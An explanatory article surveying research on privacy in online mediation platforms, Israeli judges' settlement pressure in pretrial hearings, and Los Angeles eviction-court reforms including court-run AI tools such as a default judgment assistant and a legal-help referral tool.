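Sela and Rachel Ringort, a lawyer, mediator and doctoral student at Bar-Ilan, have studied what online mediation platforms do with the data they collect. Mediation moved online rapidly during the pandemic. In a June 2021 survey of 782 American mediators and arbitrators, 65.4 percent said they worked only online.

In *An Information Flow Model of Online Mediation* (2024), Ringort and Sela treat mediation as a flow of information that the parties should control. A Hebrew companion article, *פרטיות ואוטונומיה בהליכי גישור דיגיטליים* (2024) ("Privacy and Autonomy in Digital Mediation Proceedings"), explains the model's two axes in detail.

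One axis separates internal from external information. Internal information is part of the content of the mediation, such as a party's demands, fears or finances. External information comes from using the platform and includes account details, location and activity records. A video call also shows the party's home, and researchers have recovered what was on a person's screen from the reflection in their glasses.

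The other axis is the purpose of processing the information. Internal purposes help settle the dispute, as when a mediator uses the parties' answers to work out what each needs. External purposes include advertising, improving the company's product and training AI models. The two axes give four combinations, and a platform can create risks in each.

A company breaches confidentiality if it uses what a party said in mediation for an outside purpose, such as developing its product, without that party's consent. A faulty access setting may let one side read what the other told the mediator in private, which can do damage even when everyone is trying to settle. Software that analyzes the dispute can also influence the parties' decisions. NextLevel Mediation, a platform that Ringort and Sela describe, gives parties an estimate of the likely result and cost of going to court. Such an estimate could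 correct an overconfident litigant or, if wrong, push a party into a bad settlement.

The model connects privacy with autonomy through the parties' control of information. Parties who lose control of information that leaves the mediation lose confidentiality, and those who lose control of information within it may lose some control over the outcome. Human mediators can also cause both harms, for example by passing on a secret or telling each side only part of what the other said. But ethics codes bind mediators, whereas Ringort and Sela find that Israeli law on mediation and privacy does not deal adequately with platform companies. They propose defining the companies' legal status, setting out mediators' duties when working online, and updating the general law on privacy and AI. The model identifies risks but doesn't measure how often they occur.

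### A proposal for Israeli courts

Sela has also written about how Israel should introduce online courts, in "Court 2.0: A Proposal for Institutionalizing Online Judicial Proceedings in Israel," a 2022 article in Hebrew with Sigal Ressler-Zakai. According to a note in *e-Nudging Justice*, the article examines online courts in the context of wider trends in the legal system, including a settlement culture in which judges promote settlements and few civil cases reach trial and judgment. In such a system, the design of the pages where litigants make and answer offers may affect more cases than the design of the online hearing.

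## Judges, eviction cases and AI tools run by courts

In pretrial hearings, Israeli judges put most of their effort into getting the parties to settle. They do this mostly off the record, so researchers can't learn much about it from case files. Sela, Zimerman and Alberstein sent observers to the hearings for *Judges as Gatekeepers and the Dismaying Shadow of the Law* (2018).

Trained law students attended 217 pretrial hearings at the Tel Aviv Magistrate Court, Israel's busiest trial court, between July 2016 and January 2018. The article also gives the number of hearings as 200 in one place and 300 in another. The students described everything the judge did to resolve the dispute and noted whether it went on the record. The three researchers sorted these practices into eleven themes.

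Israel is a good place for such a study because judges in its civil courts discuss settlement in open court, while American judges can do so privately in their chambers. Israeli civil courts also have no juries, and the judge who urges the parties to settle will usually decide the case if they refuse.

### How judges persuade people to settle

In nearly every hearing, the judge and the parties discussed settlement. Some judges opened by asking whether the two sides had talked, and others by demanding to know why the case hadn't settled. In just one instance, a judge said outright that a case should go to trial, after the plaintiff's lawyers had explained the legal questions it raised.

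Judges often predicted the result. In a dispute over a realtor's fee, the judge proposed 60,000 shekels (about $16,500), and the plaintiff asked for 65,000. The judge refused to bargain and said the plaintiff would get no more, and the parties settled for the proposed amount. Such a prediction is useful because it comes from the person who will probably decide the case, but it can be hard to tell from a threat. Another judge suggested that the defendants pay 35,000 shekels. When their lawyer offered 2,000, the judge replied that they would pay at least twice the proposed sum if the case went to trial. If the judge believed that, the proposal was for less than the law entitled the plaintiff to.

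Israeli judges also decide who pays the legal costs, and they may take the parties' behavior into account. One plaintiff without a lawyer turned down the court's settlement offer. The judge said that the claim was unlikely to succeed in full and that accepting the offer might spare the plaintiff from paying the defendant's costs. Unlike a lawyer, someone in their only lawsuit probably can't judge how seriously to take such a remark. Litigants waiting on the public benches for their own hearings hear these remarks too.

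Legal scholars describe settlement talks as bargaining "in the shadow of the law," because what people accept depends on what they expect from a court. Sela and colleagues argue that the judges make going to court look dismaying by presenting trials as slow, costly, uncertain and sometimes unfair. They also see a possible conflict of interest. Judges have heavy caseloads, and the court system monitors how quickly each judge closes cases, so a judge benefits from a settlement whether or not it is good for the parties.

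But some hearings show why a settlement can be the better result. One tenant had renovated an apartment without the owner's consent and sued to recover what she had spent. The judge told her that she had done nothing morally wrong but had a very weak legal case, and urged her to accept a smaller sum. She might have received nothing at trial. In a case about a schoolboy's death, the judge offered to propose a settlement based on the medical evidence, so that the family would not have to hear the testimony.

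The article cites the legal historian John Langbein, who considers it sound policy to encourage settlement as long as adjudication remains a viable alternative. The Tel Aviv hearings probably did not always meet that condition, because parties who refused to settle usually faced a trial before the same judge, who in some cases had just called their refusal irrational or even immoral.

The researchers had expected judges to use more of mediators' techniques, such as asking what each side needs or encouraging the two sides to talk. In one of the few examples, two investors were suing a start-up's founder. The judge patiently questioned him about his invention, and the parties agreed to work on a creative settlement. That hearing took 45 minutes, while some judges scheduled as many as ten hearings in an hour. Sela and colleagues want courts to train judges in these skills and adopt clear rules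 on how far judges may go in promoting settlement.

The study covers a single court, and its sample was not random, so it can't show how common each practice is across Israel. It also doesn't show how many of the parties would have settled without pressure.

### Counting judges' attention

Sela and Gabay-Egozi (2020), in *Judicial Procedural Involvement (JPI)*, measured how often judges take part in cases, either by holding a hearing or by ruling on a motion, a formal request from one side. In their Israeli data, judges took part in 60 percent of cases. In the rest, litigants dealt only with the court as an institution.

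*Judges as Gatekeepers* gives further figures from a 2018 draft of this study, which used a sample of more than 1,000 cases. The researchers read all the documents in each case because the outcome codes in electronic court records are often wrong. Judges decided 8 percent of the cases on the merits, and the parties settled 47 percent. Of the cases that ended at the pretrial stage, 66 percent settled. Litigants or their lawyers met a judge in the courtroom in only 30 percent of cases, so much of the judicial involvement reported in the published study must have been written rulings.

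Sela and Gabay-Egozi conclude that access to justice should include access to a judge's attention throughout a case. If few people get a trial, a court that counts only trials and judgments misses most of what judges do for litigants. Their measure is also practical because hearings and rulings are easy to count.

But the measure of judicial involvement does not cover the quality of a judge's attention. One Tel Aviv judge told a claimant without a lawyer, "You will pay the costs for wasting the court's time," and that hearing would count as involvement. The measure is better at identifying people who got no attention from a judge than at showing whether the others benefited.

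In the many debt, eviction and family cases in American state courts, the individual judge has become less important. According to *Managerial Courts* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, 2026), systems designed by the court have gradually replaced case-by-case judging. Courts sort cases into different procedures, arrange their calendars to influence litigants' behavior, and use templates and digital dashboards to guide decisions by judges and staff. Sela has worked on one such court with Engstrom.

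### Eviction cases in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began a partnership with two Stanford centers in 2024 to improve how it handles large numbers of small cases, starting with evictions. *A Blueprint for Expanding Access to Justice* (Engstrom, Hagan and colleagues, 2025), a report that Sela co-authored, presented the first results. The team analyzed data on 150,000 eviction filings, conducted more than 100 interviews, held focus groups and accompanied people as they tried to navigate the court's procedures.

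According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the report found that nearly 92 percent of landlords had a lawyer by 2023, compared with about 14 percent of tenants. Filings by corporate landlords had risen by 11 percent since 2019, while the share of tenants who filed an answer to the landlord's claim was shrinking. In Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* (2025), co-author Daniel Bernal said that about 57 percent of tenants did not answer. Many of them lost by default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded.

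One tenant the researchers interviewed, whom the legal newspaper Daily Journal calls John, moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed. His landlord sued, and John missed the five-day deadline to answer. The collapsed ceiling might have given him a defense, but a court can't consider one that nobody raises. Tenants now have ten days, so a larger share may answer.

The court's digital services reached few of these people. The court ran three self-help websites that were poorly connected to each other and to the tools for completing and filing forms. Court websites made up less than 0.3 percent of Google results for searches about legal help. The court had also launched an ODR platform in 2021, but both sides used it in only about 1 percent of eviction cases, and five cases settled there in two years. Most research on ODR, including Sela's experiments, examines what happens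 once people are using a platform, a stage that hardly anyone in Los Angeles reached.

The report recommended a clearer notice to tenants, with reminders by email and text message, and an online tool for finding legal help. It also recommended an AI system to check requests for default judgments and a better ODR platform where people could reach a mediator by phone or video. It proposed tailoring notices to a tenant's city and language. Tenants' rights in Los Angeles County vary by city, so this tailoring seems easy to defend, although Sela has urged caution about personalized court procedures.

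The researchers also wanted the court to collect better data, for example by texting surveys to litigants and extracting the reason for each eviction from the complaint. In 2026, the tenant advocacy group SAJE listed Los Angeles among eight California counties that do not report how their eviction cases end.

Landlords and their lawyers called the study unfair and unrealistic, according to the Daily Journal's *Landlords push back on Stanford study criticizing eviction practices* (2025). They argued that it ignored the financial and procedural burdens on property owners. Tenant advocates replied that tenants need lawyers even when eviction is inevitable.

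The landlords are right that each month of delay can mean another month of unpaid rent. The figures on lawyers and missing answers also don't show how many tenants would have won. Stanford's Rhode Center says many tenants with viable defenses fail to respond, but it gives no percentage. Still, a landlord with a sound claim loses little if the tenant understands the notice, and a court that hears only one side can't easily tell which claims are sound.

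### What the court has changed

The Stanford team has rewritten the notice that the court sends to every eviction defendant. The new version uses plain language, has QR codes that link to case materials, and comes with text message reminders. The team plans to test these changes in a randomized trial. The plan is close to what Sela proposed for court websites in 2019, although the trial mainly concerns a notice. It should be easy to count how many more tenants answer, but the researchers will also have to find out whether those tenants do better than if they had not answered. The Rhode Center is also working with the company ODR.com on a new ODR system for the court.

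In March 2026, the court began a settlement pilot at the Stanley Mosk Courthouse. According to the Mayor's Fund for Los Angeles' *Thousands of Angelenos Facing Eviction Now Have a Free Lifeline Before Trial* (2026), court-trained temporary judges hold mandatory settlement conferences before trial. First Legal, a litigation services company, says landlords must serve tenants with a notice about the help available. The Daily Journal reports that a second pilot, at the Compton Courthouse, combines mediation with money for back rent. It is unclear whether the Stanford report prompted either pilot.

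In the Stanley Mosk pilot, a case that doesn't settle goes back to a judicial officer, so the person urging the parties to settle is not supposed to be the one who decides. This avoids one of the problems that Sela and her colleagues saw in Tel Aviv, and it probably makes it easier for the parties to refuse a settlement. In an American survey cited in *Judges as Gatekeepers*, lawyers thought judges assigned to a case were much more biased in settlement conferences than other judges. But a conference before trial doesn't help a tenant who has already lost by default.

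### The case for courthouse AI

Two of the Los Angeles projects are examples of courthouse AI, meaning AI tools that a court provides or runs. *Courthouse AI and Access to Justice in the United States* (Engstrom, Sela and Knowlton, 2025), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume, discusses this kind of AI. Stanford also lists *AI and Access to Justice* (Engstrom and Sela, 2025), whose subtitle is about how AI "may (or may not)" change busy American courts. It is probably an earlier version of the same chapter, because the two volumes have the same editors.

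At a Stanford seminar reported in Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), Engstrom made his own case for courthouse AI, though Sela may not agree with all of it. About 20 million civil cases reach American courts each year, and in roughly three-quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer. Engstrom thinks AI could translate legal language into plain English, match people's problems with possible solutions and automate some of the courts' work. Because AI can invent facts and reproduce bias, he favors tools that don't depend on complex legal reasoning.

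He prefers courts to a purely private market because he wants the tools to be trustworthy and to serve people with low incomes. Private firms have little reason to build products for tenants who can't pay. Courts also have practical advantages, since they already send papers to every defendant and many people go to the courthouse first when they get into legal trouble.

Engstrom describes two ways for courts to get such tools, which he calls "make" and "buy." A court that makes its own needs technical staff, and most courts have few. A court that "buys," in his sense, makes itself more accessible to private providers. But the rules on who may give legal advice restrict what those providers can offer. The country also has about 14,000 local court jurisdictions without common technology, so a product built for one may not work in another.

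### Two tools for Los Angeles

The first tool, the default judgment assistant, checks whether a plaintiff has met the legal requirements to win against an absent defendant. This matters a great deal in debt cases, because 95 percent of debtors in Los Angeles never file an answer. California law requires a company that has bought a debt to state when the debt arose and how much is owed, and to attach records that prove it. Court staff must compare these statements with long declarations and pages of credit card bills.

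Bernal and a team of law students did this by hand, which took about half an hour per case. They recorded whether each file complied and where the evidence was, so that the developers could check the AI's answers against theirs. Bernal considers such a thorough review impractical for the court's staff, who process up to 30,000 of these cases a year. Reviewing 30,000 cases would take 15,000 hours, or about eight full-time jobs. In a court with 4,600 employees, that would be expensive but possible. The tool could matter more in smaller courts, which, as Engstrom points out, may have nobody to do the work.

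Unlike an ODR platform, the assistant can protect people who never respond. In the city of Los Angeles, a landlord can't evict a tenant for owing less than the fair market rent, yet a city study found that 17 percent of eviction notices were for smaller amounts. Software could catch this from the landlord's own papers, but it could not have helped John, because a landlord has no reason to mention a collapsed ceiling.

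There is still little evidence on accuracy. The Rhode Center says the team has developed the assistant and that it will support human reviewers without replacing them, but gives no error rates. Stanford HAI reports that the assistant could catch "up to 10% of problematic judgments." Taken literally, this means it would miss at least nine out of ten, so Engstrom may have meant that up to a tenth of all default judgments have problems. A trial should also check whether staff still read the file after the software finds nothing wrong. A missed error can cost a debtor part of their wages, which is worse than the few minutes staff lose to a false alarm.

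The second tool refers people to legal help. Court staff have to stay neutral and often don't know which organizations can take a particular tenant, so they may hand out a list of about 40. People tell the new tool where they live, what language they speak and how far their case has gone, and it suggests around three suitable organizations. A wrong referral would be less serious than bad legal advice, but a tenant with ten days to respond has little time to call organizations that can't help. The tool's suggestions could be biased if, for instance, its database lists few organizations that work in a tenant's language.

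### Doubts about the approach

NAPCO's *How Courts Can Help Solve the Access-to-Justice Problem* (2026), from an association of American court leaders, argues that good legal tools already exist and that the difficulty is getting them to litigants. NAPCO says search engines send people to courts instead of low-cost self-help providers. This seems to conflict with the Stanford finding that court websites rarely appear in search results, though the two may have looked at different searches. If NAPCO is right, a court might do more good by directing people to existing services than by building its own, which is roughly what the referral tool does.

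Richard Schauffler of Principal Justice Solutions raises a different objection in an article from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software. He thinks the legal process is too complicated, expensive and full of jargon, and that automating it with AI won't change that. This objection applies to the one-stop website that the Stanford report proposes, which would guide people through the existing forms. It applies less to the default judgment assistant, because that tool enforces rules that already protect debtors but courts don't always have time to apply.

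Many people already use AI without waiting for courts to provide it. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented litigant rose from a long-term average of 11 percent to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly in types of cases that rely on formulaic documents. Chatbots probably explain part of the increase. Some of these people may have good claims that they could not have written up before, but AI also makes mistakes that are hard for them to notice. Even lawyers miss these mistakes, and by December 2025 court filings citing cases made up by AI were so common that judges were raising the fines for lawyers who submitted them.
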